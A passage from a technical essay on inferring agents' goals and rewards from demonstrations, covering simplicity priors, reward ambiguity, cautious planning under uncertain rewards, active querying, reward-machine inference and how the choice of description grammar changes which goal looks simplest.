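The paper compares ROTE with two other methods. AutoToM has a language model propose goals and beliefs, then works out which would lead to the observed actions. The other method asks a language model directly for the next action. One test used ten scripted agents in a grid world with coloured blocks, another used people playing in the same world, and a third used simulated household robots, where the task was to predict the robot's next tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when every method used the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Chance is the accuracy of guessing uniformly among 6 actions in the grid world or 19 in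 the household.

| Behaviour | Chance | AutoToM | Language model alone | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 17 | 20 | 34 | 48 |
| People, several steps ahead | 17 | 16 | 17 | 31 |
| Household robots, next tool | 5 | 5 | 17 | 44 |

ROTE clearly did best, reaching 52, 33 and 54 per cent with the best model for each test. But AutoToM was at chance on people and robots, and scored zero in every test with the other two language models. The comparison therefore shows that one automated form of inverse planning failed with small language models, which is weak evidence against explaining behaviour by goals.

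ROTE's programs also transferred to new grids. After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted the same agent's moves in a different grid more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original. A routine such as "follow the wall clockwise" can apply to any grid with walls.

In the human study, 10 participants acted out their own interpretations of the ten scripts. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this play and predicted the next five actions. Jha and colleagues report that, overall, ROTE predicted the players' behaviour about as well as the human predictors did. The setting favoured ROTE because the players were following scripts, though the human predictors saw three example trajectories first. ROTE was better on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people were much better on tasks with a goal,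 such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues suggest that more powerful language models may close the gap.

### What a script leaves out

In the grid world, the script "walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the switch, press it" might predict every demonstration perfectly. But if somebody removes the key, the script doesn't predict what the agent will do next, whereas an agent that wants only the switch on will go straight to it. The script also contains no notion of a mistake. An observer who has only the script cannot tell whether the agent wanted to make the detour to the key or made it because of a false belief, and so cannot tell whether the agent would welcome a shortcut.

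Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions. They suggest that if beliefs are simply dispositions to act, then inferring a program's internal states and the rules for moving between them amounts to inferring beliefs. Even on that view, the program does not rank outcomes the agent has never faced, and a helper needs such a ranking.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them. An example from Orseau and colleagues supports this. The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo just reacts to the board, and describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers. The description "it wants to win at Go" is only a few words long, yet anyone with a strong Go-playing planner can use it to predict a good deal of the network's play. The 2025 paper also warns that behaviour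 may not distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. An agent that always wins by a wide margin may want to win, or may want to win by a wide margin.

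## When the shortest consistent program is the wrong goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns an observer who has to infer both the planner and the reward. Even if the observer has the right planner and a fixed grammar, the shortest program that explains the demonstrations can describe the wrong goal, and in some cases watching the agent for longer doesn't help.

### The coin at the edge

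In the grid world, "on coin" and "at right edge" each take 3 bits. Suppose that in every recording the coin lies at the right-hand end of a corridor one cell wide. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the edge then walk the same way and make the same mistakes with the same probabilities. The ratio of the two goals' posterior probabilities is

2^(L_edge − L_coin) × P(D | coin) / P(D | edge),

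where L is a program's length and D stands for the demonstrations. The second factor is 1 after any number of recordings, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. If the grammar charged two more bits for the edge, the coin would be four times as probable from the first recording to the last. An observer who reported only the shortest program would give no sign that the question was open.

The coincidence has to be exact, because in an open room an agent whose goal was the edge would sometimes reach it at another cell, so repeated visits to the coin's cell would gradually favour the coin. A single recording with the coin at the left-hand end could shift the odds much more. If walking left were 4 bits more surprising under the edge goal, the odds in favour of the coin would go from 1:1 to 16:1.

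*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deliberately sets up a similar coincidence. A simulated robot has two sensors that agree about the terrain everywhere in the training world, so a reward based on either one produces the same behaviour. In the test world, lava gives the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. Trained networks can learn the wrong cue in much the same way.

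### What a clause has to save

Many goals have a main part and some conditions, such as "press the switch, but keep off the wet floor". Take two programs that differ by one condition, which adds c bits of length and makes the average demonstration s bits less surprising. If the penalty weight w multiplies length, the longer program has the lower total after n demonstrations only when n·s > w·c, or

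n > w·c / s.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put their weight θ on the surprise instead, which gives n > c / (θ·s). The two rules agree when the weight is 1.

Suppose a condition adds 5 bits to the program and the length penalty has a weight of 1. If the condition saves 4 bits per demonstration, two demonstrations are enough to justify it, as with the key and the switch. If it saves 0.05 bits per demonstration, the observer needs more than 100. If it saves nothing because the floor was dry in every recording, no number of demonstrations is enough.

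A clause that saves few bits on average often covers a condition that is rare but matters a lot when it occurs. Suppose the wet floor blocks the direct route in one recording out of 80, and the agent's detour then carries 4 extra bits of surprise under the shorter program, which lacks the wet-floor clause. One detour doesn't save enough bits to justify adding the clause, so the search treats it as noise. A second detour would justify the clause, but on average it doesn't appear until the 160th recording, and there is a 64 per cent chance that the clause is still missing after 100.

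This affects safety conditions most, because the score does not measure harm. A clause can save at most the surprise of the detour under the shorter program, which depends on how far the agent went out of its way, not on what it was avoiding. A puddle and a pool of lava that cause the same detour therefore justify almost the same number of bits. Hazards that regularly lie in the way are easier to learn. In the recharging task that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored, the "avoid lava" clause saved about 17 bits over six demonstrations, or nearly 3 each, so a 5-bit version would save more bits than it adds by the second demonstration.

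A short program helps with safety in one respect. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) considers an observer who wants to be certain which states are unsafe. If an expert passes up a route that scores better on the task, some state on that route must be unsafe, but the observer can identify which one only if other demonstrations show that every other state on the route is safe. The observer therefore can't be certain that a state deep inside an unsafe region is unsafe, and can prove this for at most an outer shell as thick as the longest possible step. A program such as "avoid red tiles" also covers the interior without being any longer, and this will usually be correct.

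### Rewards that agree in one world only

Programs that return numbers can also reward the same behaviour differently. The best-known example is potential-based shaping, which is the free function v in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Shaping doesn't change behaviour because, if v is 0 wherever an episode ends, v's contributions cancel along any path except for its value at the starting state, which the agent can't change.

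The shortest of these equivalent rewards may be the wrong one. Suppose a robot always travels from a door to the only switch in the building, and a bad wheel makes some directions harder than others. Its true penalty is 2 for each step left, 0 for each step right, and 1 for each step up or down. A shorter program gives a penalty of 1 for every step. Any step left requires an extra step right to reach the switch, and the pair adds 2 to the total under both programs. The two totals therefore differ by the same constant on every route from the door to the switch, so without discounting, recordings of the robot's trips can't show which program is correct. Now suppose someone adds a second switch, so that one is three steps left of the door and the other is four steps right. Under the shorter program, the robot would go left, for a penalty of 3 instead of 4. It actually goes right, because its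 true penalty is 6 for going left and 0 for going right.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function. Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals only which actions are best in the states the agent visits. Multiplying the whole reward by 10 leaves this behaviour unchanged, as do many less regular changes. Noisy-rational behaviour with a known β is more informative, because an agent with larger rewards chooses more consistently. Apart from shaping, the main remaining ambiguity is how reward is distributed among an action's possible outcomes for a given average.

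In practice the extra information can be tiny. Suppose a robot takes two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1, to avoid lava, and the penalty for crossing the lava is either 10 or 1,000. With β = 1, the robot would cross about once in 3,000 chances if the penalty were 10 and practically never if it were 1,000, so each detour favours 1,000 by about 0.0005 bits. If writing 1,000 takes 7 bits more than writing 10, the observer needs to see about 14,500 such detours to prefer 1,000. But if the detour took 50 extra steps, the robot would cross the lava under a penalty of 10 and avoid it under a penalty of 1,000.

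Redistribution causes worse trouble when the world changes. Imagine a ledge where wind pushes the robot off one time in 32. A reward that gives 31 for being pushed off and −1 for staying on averages zero, so it has the same effect there as no reward. On a ledge where the wind pushes the robot off half the time, the same reward averages 15 per step, and the robot would seek the ledge out. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new world's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be chosen to have any average values in the new world. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. A preference for short programs helps somewhat here, because adding a clause about the wind makes a program longer.

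*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that a learned reward transfers to arbitrary new dynamics or to a new discount factor, although new starting positions cause no difficulty. Skalse and colleagues write that where the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", and a simplicity prior is one such bias.

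Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in two sufficiently different worlds can identify a reward up to a constant, but their result assumes perfect knowledge of the policies. With finite data, an observer can get a nearly perfect fit at best. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the two worlds are different enough and a learned reward makes both agents look nearly optimal, yet the same reward leads to very poor behaviour in a third world.

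### Acting on several candidates at once

The observer doesn't have to commit to one program. After a single demonstration with the key and the switch, an assistant that adopts the top candidate presses the switch without the key and has a 43 per cent chance of failing the agent. An assistant that fetches the key first takes a detour but satisfies all three candidate goals.

The same approach can preserve the influence of a safety clause that the length penalty has ranked low. If no recording has tested a 5-bit clause, the program with the clause keeps its prior odds of 1 to 32 against the program without it, or a probability of 3 per cent if only those two are compared. If the clause assigns a reward of −1,000 to crossing a tile, the expected reward for crossing is about −30, so a detour with a reward of −2 is better. But a clause that assigns +1,000 to crossing may be just as short. With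 both clauses in the posterior, the expected reward for crossing is zero, and an assistant that maximises expected reward crosses the tile instead of taking the detour.

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case. They treat the reward the designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training world scores well under the true reward. If the training world had no lava, rewards that differ only in how they value lava therefore remain about equally plausible. The robot samples rewards from the resulting posterior and chooses the path with the highest total when each step gets the lowest reward that any sample assigns it.

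In the test world, 5 per cent of the cells were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it, while the cautious robot largely avoided it, even with two conflicting sensors. The cautious robot also did well when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It did less well when a classifier not trained on lava first sorted each cell into a familiar terrain type. The experiments used small worlds, and the rewards were weighted sums of features, not programs.

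*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a tile of unknown reward lies on the short route to a goal. When the learner plans with the average reward, it values the short route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward estimate, the short route's value falls to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour.

Worst-case planning requires choosing what counts as zero, because an option worth zero under every candidate reward wins unless another option beats it under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. They also point out that worst-case planning makes a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava.

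In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do without probabilities. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data, then treat it as correct. They instead choose the action, policy or estimate whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. If even that loss is too large, the evidence is inadequate for the purpose, and the observer has to collect more or accept a weaker guarantee. When the task is to output a reward, the safest answer may be a compromise that doesn't fit the data.

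This approach would be useless with an unrestricted set of programs, because for every tile the agent has never stepped on, some program marks it as deadly. A length-based prior can keep such programs from dominating by giving them little weight or by excluding those above some length. Simplicity seems more defensible for this purpose than for choosing a single program.

However, the assistant can't resolve the coin example by being cautious. When the coin and the edge are at opposite ends of the corridor, it can't finish at both, so it needs more evidence about which one is the goal.

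### Choosing what to watch and what to ask

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the world in which the expert gives the next demonstration. It first cycles through the available worlds to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the world whose demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

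The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders evenly, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same.

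Under their guarantee, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations in the worlds the learner could choose from. In any other world, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from features of the reward that none of the available worlds reveals. Corridors that all have the coin at the right would leave this kind of loss. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known, though a wrong noise level only adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

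Not every ambiguity is worth resolving. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner who already knows which action is better may not need to know by how much. Similarly, an assistant that will only work in corridors with the coin at the right has no reason to ask what to do when the coin is at the left.

The observer can also question the agent directly. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of behaviour would, with unlimited data, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, study how many questions it takes to identify a program by asking for its output on chosen inputs. If the target has prior probability p and every answer is guaranteed to supply at least g bits, their procedure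 stops after at most

(1/g)·log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

questions. For an 8-bit program and answers worth at least one bit, that is eight questions. Each extra bit of length adds at most 1/g questions, so a long goal is slower to find but not out of reach.

The procedure stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the posterior probability. Chan and Cotterell prove that it returns the wrong group exactly when some group with a higher prior than the target's agrees with every answer so far. If the edge program is two bits longer than the coin program and these are the only candidates, the coin program starts with 80 per cent of the probability, so the procedure stops before the first question.

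Chan and Cotterell used language models as priors on 1,114 Python functions and found them overconfident, since the group given the highest probability was correct much less often than that probability implied. Choosing questions by expected information still improved accuracy for five of the six models. With ten examples to start from, accuracy rose from 30 to 42 per cent for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, but fell from 26 to 23 per cent for Ministral-8B. People may find it easier to choose between descriptions than to supply outputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents a tool that writes multiple-choice questions in which each option describes a cluster of similar programs. In four domains, it identified the intended program more reliably than existing methods.

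### Active inference of reward machines

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) applies the idea to goals that need memory. A reward machine is an automaton that moves between nodes as the agent enters labelled cells, and assigns a reward to each transition. In most earlier methods, the labels, such as "pickup point", were supplied in advance. Shehab and colleagues infer both the labels and the machine, using only the cells the agent has passed through and the probabilities of its next actions.

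The evidence consists of pairs of histories. If a robot in a given cell chooses its next action with different probabilities after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. Given a maximum number of nodes, a logic solver looks for every combination of machine and labelling that sends the two histories in each such pair to different nodes, and doesn't stop at the first one that fits.

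The main theorem shows that histories of length |S|·u² are long enough, where |S| is the number of cells and u is the maximum number of nodes in a machine. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. At each step, there are at most |S|·u² possible combinations of the robot's cell and the two machines' nodes. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final nodes. So if a pair of longer histories shows that the candidate is wrong, a pair of shorter ones does too.

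For a 4-by-4 grid and four nodes, the sufficient length is 256, which is far beyond what the solver can handle because the number of histories grows exponentially with length. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with all histories up to a short length and sample machines that still fit. They then look for pairs of slightly longer histories that half of the sampled machines place in the same node and half place in different nodes. They check up to 250 such pairs against the agent's policy, add those with different action probabilities to the constraints, and repeat with longer histories. A pair with matching probabilities doesn't rule out any machines, since an agent can act the same way in two different nodes.

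In one task, a robot moved between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 combinations fitted the histories of length 3. With a sample of 100 machines, all 15 trials had narrowed these down to the correct machine by length 12, apart from the names of nodes and labels. Random questions had made no useful progress by length 20. In the other task, a robot patrolled four rooms in order. With a sample of 200 machines, 29 of 30 trials succeeded by length 13, while random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The table compares the chosen questions with an exhaustive search on the patrol task.

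| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Differing pairs | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The theorem covers exhaustive histories of the sufficient length and does not guarantee that the chosen questions will achieve the same result sooner. If the solver's complete list shrinks to renamings of one machine, that machine must be correct, because true constraints never rule out the true machine. This reasoning requires a correct bound on the number of nodes, an exact model of the world, and the agent's exact action probabilities after every history considered, including histories the agent would almost never produce.

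Exact probabilities are equivalent to an unlimited supply of demonstrations, so in this setting no condition drops out for being rare, which probably helped with the danger zone. In practice an observer would have to estimate the probabilities from recordings, and rare histories would again supply little evidence. The coin at the edge would remain ambiguous even with perfect knowledge, because the guarantee covers behaviour in one known world, where a label is just a group of cells. The inferred machine would reward reaching the last cell of the corridor and would not define a reward for a coin that somebody had moved. A separate step determines the sizes of the rewards, and that step is still subject to shaping.

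### How far the data are to blame

In the case of the coin and the edge, the failure comes from the demonstrations and would affect any prior, not just one that favours short programs. A prior learned from human goals might favour coins, and might well be correct, but it would be relying on what other people want rather than on anything this agent did. Most of the ambiguity in numerical rewards also comes from the demonstrations. The method of Villin and colleagues has no length penalty, and its guarantee still includes a loss that more demonstrations can't remove.

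This defense is less convincing for dropped clauses, because the recordings do contain evidence for them and the penalty outweighs it. The defender can answer that a prefix code has room for up to 32 clauses of 5 bits, and with that many to choose from, one will often fit an accidental detour. A search without a penalty would adopt that clause. Five bits is roughly the right penalty for picking one clause out of 32.

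That justifies penalizing clauses in general, but not giving every clause of the same length the same penalty. Before seeing any recordings, an observer who knows that robots usually need to avoid lava can give "avoid lava" a shorter code than "avoid the third tile". The observer can also keep the longer program in the posterior and take the detour even while that program's probability is only 3 per cent. Both options are possible with the same demonstrations, so when a search drops a safety clause and the robot then drives into the lava, the decision to act on the shortest program alone is partly to blame.

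## How the choice of grammar changes which goal is simplest

Whoever writes a grammar decides whether "avoid lava" or "avoid the third tile" gets the shorter code, and makes a similar decision about every other goal, often without meaning to. The usual reassurance is a theorem from the 1960s that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant.

### The invariance theorem

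Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x on two universal machines, U and V. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses a translator, which is a program for U that imitates V. Such a program exists because U can run any program. Let c be its length in bits. When the translator is placed in front of the shortest V-program for x, U treats the remaining bits as V would and outputs x. This combined program has K_V(x) + c bits, so the shortest U-program for x cannot be longer than that. A translator in the other direction, with c′ bits, gives the reverse inequality. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently, and describes the constant as the length of an interpreter, such as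 a LISP program that runs another language.

This is a strong result for long objects. If both translators take 1,000 bits, changing machines alters the complexity of a million-bit object by at most 0.1 per cent of its size. But when two short objects are compared, the description of one may grow by up to c bits while the other's shrinks by up to c′ bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that they keep their order only if they were more than c + c′ bits apart, which is 2,000 bits here. "Switch on" and "key, then switch" are 5 bits apart, so the theorem does not guarantee that they keep theirs.

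Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that for two fixed machines, the complexities per digit converge as the sequence gets longer, but if the sequence is fixed before the machines are chosen, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies to inferring a goal, because the goal is short and the language has not yet been chosen. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) adds that even a random-looking string has a short description in some language, though strings that were compressible in another language may not be compressible in that one. Armstrong and Mindermann concede an example of such a language, in which one symbol stands for the reasonable planner and reward.

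### Two altered grammars

This effect can occur even when no one designs the language to produce it. Suppose the observer in the grid world has a camera that detects colours and shapes instead of objects, so its programmer replaces the atoms "key held" and "on coin" with "on yellow" and "on round". There are still four atoms, and each still takes 3 bits as a complete goal.

In the corridor where the coin always lies at the right-hand end, the agent also walks past a yellow mat and a round drain, so neither colour nor shape alone explains where it stops. In the colour-and-shape grammar, the goal "on coin" therefore becomes both(on yellow, on round), which takes 8 bits, while "at right edge" still takes 3. The odds, which were even in the original grammar, are now 32 to 1 in favour of the edge, and more walks down the corridor don't change them.

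A recording with the coin at the left-hand end would help, but less than before. If it favours the coin by 4 bits, the odds for the edge fall from 32:1 to 2:1, so the observer needs a second such recording before the coin leads.

Another variant of the original grammar replaces "at right edge" with an atom called "keyed switch", which means the same as then(key held, switch on). A programmer might well add this atom after watching many agents open locked rooms. The table gives the length of the shortest program for each goal.

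| Goal | Original grammar | Colours and shapes | With "keyed switch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Key, then switch | 8 | none | 3 |
| On the coin | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| At the right edge | 3 | 3 | none |

With the new atom, "key, then switch" becomes the most probable goal after a single demonstration. Its total is 3 bits, against 7 for "switch on" and 9 for having both in either order, so its posterior probability among the three is 93 per cent. In the original grammar, the same demonstration left it at 29 per cent, behind "switch on". The new atom saves the observer a demonstration if the agent does want the key first, but makes the observer confident in the wrong goal if the detour was an accident.

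The entries marked "none" are worse than long programs because a goal that the grammar cannot express has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the grammar included "keyed switch" but not the edge, the observer in the corridor would be certain that the agent wants the coin rather than the edge.

The invariance theorem does not apply to these grammars, because they are not universal languages. They have no way even to define a name once and reuse it. Translating a goal into colours and shapes therefore means expanding every mention of the coin, so a goal that mentions the coin three times becomes 15 bits longer. The added length grows with the number of mentions, so no fixed constant bounds it for all goals.

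### One goal with many spellings

In the colour-and-shape grammar, the coin has two 8-bit spellings, because both(a, b) and both(b, a) mean the same thing. Counting two spellings instead of one halves the odds in favour of the edge, from 32:1 to 16:1.

There are longer spellings too, since both(a, a) means the same as a. Let x be the total probability of all the programs that contain only the atom a and any number of "both"s. Such a program is either the atom itself, with probability 1/8, or "both" applied to two programs of the same kind, so

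x = 1/8 + x²/4,

which gives x ≈ 0.129. The same reasoning with two atoms gives 0.268 for all programs built from a, b and "both". Subtracting those that mention only one of the atoms leaves about 0.0096 for the goal "a and b". That corresponds to 6.7 bits, compared with 8 for the shortest spelling, and the odds in favour of the edge fall to about 13 to 1.

The two ways of counting can also favor different goals. Suppose a room has three switches, each with its own 3-bit atom, and an agent presses red, then green, then blue. The goal of having all three on takes 13 bits and has 12 spellings of that length, because the atoms can go in six orders and the "both"s can nest in two ways. The goal of pressing them in the observed order, then(then(red, green), blue), also takes 13 bits but has only one spelling of that length. If all six orders are equally convenient, an agent that only wants the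 switches on would choose this order a sixth of the time. Counting one shortest spelling per goal therefore favors the ordered goal by 6 to 1, while counting all the 13-bit spellings favors the all-on goal by 2 to 1.

If each goal is scored by its shortest spelling, the ordered goal is six times as probable as the unordered one after one demonstration. Summing over the 13-bit spellings instead makes the unordered goal twice as probable as the ordered one, because 12 × 1/6 = 2. After a second demonstration in the same order, both methods favor the ordered goal, since the ratio under the sum falls to 12 × 1/36 = 1/3.

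Neither method is inherently more correct. The factor of 12 comes from the syntax, and it would vanish if the grammar required the arguments of "both" to be in alphabetical order. Allowing only one way to write each meaning removes the double counting, but someone still has to choose which one. A universal language does not solve the problem either. Sterkenburg points out that, for the machines Solomonoff's method uses, the shortest description and the total probability of all descriptions do not match even up to a constant.

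### One automaton or several

The search for finite automata provides the best evidence that the choice of grammar affects a working system. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues represented each task as one automaton. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* uses the same search but represents a task as several small automata, all of which must accept the agent's path.

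The task "visit a and later b, and also visit c and later d" combines two ordered pairs of places. An automaton for one pair needs three states: nothing relevant has happened, the first place has been reached, or both have been reached in order. A single automaton for the whole task must track every combination, so it needs 3 × 3 = 9 states. With k pairs it would need 3^k states, while k separate automata need only 3k in total. The difference between the two encodings therefore grows without limit as k increases, whereas description lengths under two universal machines differ by at most a constant.

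The paper gives a formula for an automaton's size based on the number of states, accepting states and transitions. With logarithms to base 2, the task of doing both pairs takes about 120 bits as a single nine-state automaton and about 39 bits as a conjunction of two three-state automata. A looser task, which the agent completes by doing either pair, takes about 69 bits as a single five-state automaton. An observer who writes tasks as single automata will therefore find "either pair" simpler than "both pairs" by about 50 bits. Writing tasks as conjunctions reverses the order, because "either pair" has no comparably short form as a conjunction.

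A repeat of the grid-world experiment with a different encoding returned three small automata that together matched the true task exactly: recharge, avoid lava, and dry off after touching water. The single automaton from the original experiment had allowed a sequence of tiles that the task rules out. The new search took about as long and needed a similar number of conjectured examples, fewer than 60, so the improvement came from the encoding rather than from more searching.

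The demonstrations alone could not identify the true task on this grid, because many automata explained them equally well. The conjunctive encoding identified it because the task happened to consist of three separate rules. People often describe tasks as lists of rules, which is a reason to expect the same bias to help elsewhere, but the paper tests it on demonstrations of only one task. The encoding would be at a disadvantage if an agent's goal were to achieve either of two things, so this result does not show that conjunctions are the better encoding in general.

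Using several automata also makes "smallest" ambiguous. One solution may use two automata with three states each, and another may use one with two states and one with four. Neither is smaller in every respect. The solver returns every solution that no other solution beats in every respect, and the choice between them then depends on the size formula.

### Charging for the grammar

The "keyed switch" atom made one goal 5 bits shorter, apparently for nothing. An obvious response is to count the bits needed to define it. The observer then minimises

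L(grammar) + L(programs, given the grammar) + surprise,

with the middle and last terms summed over all the agents observed.

Suppose the observer adds "keyed switch" to the original four atoms instead of replacing one. Defining it takes at least the 8 bits of then(key held, switch on). With five equally likely atoms, naming one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits instead of 2, so the new goal takes 3.3 bits and every other mention of an atom becomes 0.3 bits longer. For a single agent, the definition and the goal together take 11.3 bits, compared with 8 without the new atom, so adding it makes the total description longer. If two agents share the goal, the atom saves about 1.4 bits overall, provided that no other goals have to be written down. With ten such agents, it saves almost 39. Adding an atom to make one favoured goal look simple therefore shortens the total description only if enough agents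 share that goal.

Library learning automates this calculation. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to write programs by building up its own language. It repeatedly searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, adds the most useful fragments shared by many of the solutions to its library, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. It adds a fragment only if that reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it.

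The rewriting matters because solutions rarely share text. One program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Both apply an operation to each element, but this common code appears only after both programs have been rewritten. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs in this example. Ellis and colleagues represent them all in a structure with about a million nodes, which the system can build in minutes.

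The learned libraries make programs much shorter. After training on 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder had built about 20 new functions, including one that finds the nth largest number in a list. A program that sorts a list needs five function calls with these functions, but 32 with only the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take over 10^72 years to find the 32-call version. Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 unseen text-editing problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards.

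The researchers also tried storing whole solutions as new primitives, without looking for shared parts. The full system solved more unseen tasks than this version in every domain, which suggests that compression finds pieces worth reusing. In another experiment, the system started with little more than recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of LISP. After about five days on 64 processors, it had reinvented standard functions that the earlier experiments had supplied from the start. This is encouraging, since it shows that a poor starting language can grow into something like a better one.

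These were programs for known tasks, though, not goals inferred from behaviour. A text-editing program that fails its examples is wrong, but in the corridor, the edge and the coin both fit the observed behaviour. A library learned from agents that chased coins would make the coin goal shorter to write, and one learned from agents that patrolled edges would shorten the edge goal instead. Counting the length of definitions also doesn't determine which primitives the language starts with. The coin needs a definition if those primitives are colours and shapes, but not if they are objects. GRACE's shared functions shorten later reward programs, but the search doesn't use a length penalty to decide which functions to keep.

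### Borrowing a vocabulary from people

Another approach takes the primitives from the way people talk about a domain. Davidson and colleagues did this by hand, adding predicates to fit the games their participants described. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) automate much of this work for physics puzzles. A person or a language model supplies labels such as "ball rolls over obstacle". They then search for a short program that detects each labelled pattern in a simulation, using a language model to write the code. Reward programs can use these detectors as primitives.

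A detector scores well if it gives similar annotations to simulations that look alike and adds something to the existing library. It scores worse if its code is long or runs slowly. The length penalty therefore applies when the detector enters the library, not each time a reward program uses it. Once "ball rolls over obstacle" is in the library, a goal that uses it can be short, even if the underlying geometry is intricate. A pattern that nobody proposed a label for may need a much longer program.

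The right vocabulary also varies between domains. In *Parsing the Language of Expression*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) examine programs that search for a formula to fit data. They collected expressions from 10,000 papers in each of several sciences and measured which symbols occur together. Sines and cosines are common in physics, for example, while exponential and logistic functions are more common in biology. The researchers report that searches were faster and more accurate when they used these frequencies as a prior and added typical combinations to the set of operators. If goals behave like formulas, a grammar fitted to kitchens will rank goals differently from one fitted to warehouses, and each ranking may be right in its own setting.

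### Trying several grammars

An observer who has no good reason to prefer one grammar can check whether the conclusion depends on the choice. After one demonstration with the key and the switch, "switch on" is more probable under the original grammar, while "key, then switch" is more probable under the grammar with "keyed switch". After two, "key, then switch" is more probable under both, with a probability of 73 per cent under the original grammar and 99 per cent under the other. So the observer should not settle on a goal after one demonstration, but can be fairly confident in "key, then switch" after two.

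If two grammars differ by d bits in how much longer they make one goal than another, and each demonstration provides s bits of evidence for one of the goals, then the choice of grammar delays the decision between them by about d/s demonstrations. Here d is 5 and s is 4. In the corridor s is 0, so the grammars never converge on the same goal, and the check correctly shows that the recordings have not settled which goal is right. The check seems the most useful remedy for a practical system, because it needs no agreement on which grammar is best.

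Trying several grammars requires choosing which ones to try. One could instead sample languages, as *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) does for short strings of symbols. The paper samples the space of Turing machines, which are simple formal models of a computer, and calls the result an objective estimate of complexity. But sampling needs a rule for how often each machine comes up, and that rule is a prior over languages.

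In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a natural way to weight universal computers that nobody would have to choose. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate, so he imagined computers imitating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. If those frequencies converged, they could serve as the weights. Müller proved that they do not converge over the set of all universal computers, and argues that the reason would defeat any similar attempt. They sometimes converge when the set is restricted to certain kinds of computer, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

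### Bad universal priors

A more modest proposal is to accept any language that a short translator connects to a familiar one. The motive, as *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) puts it, is that nobody wants too much information "to be hidden in the decoder". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a few hidden bits can do.

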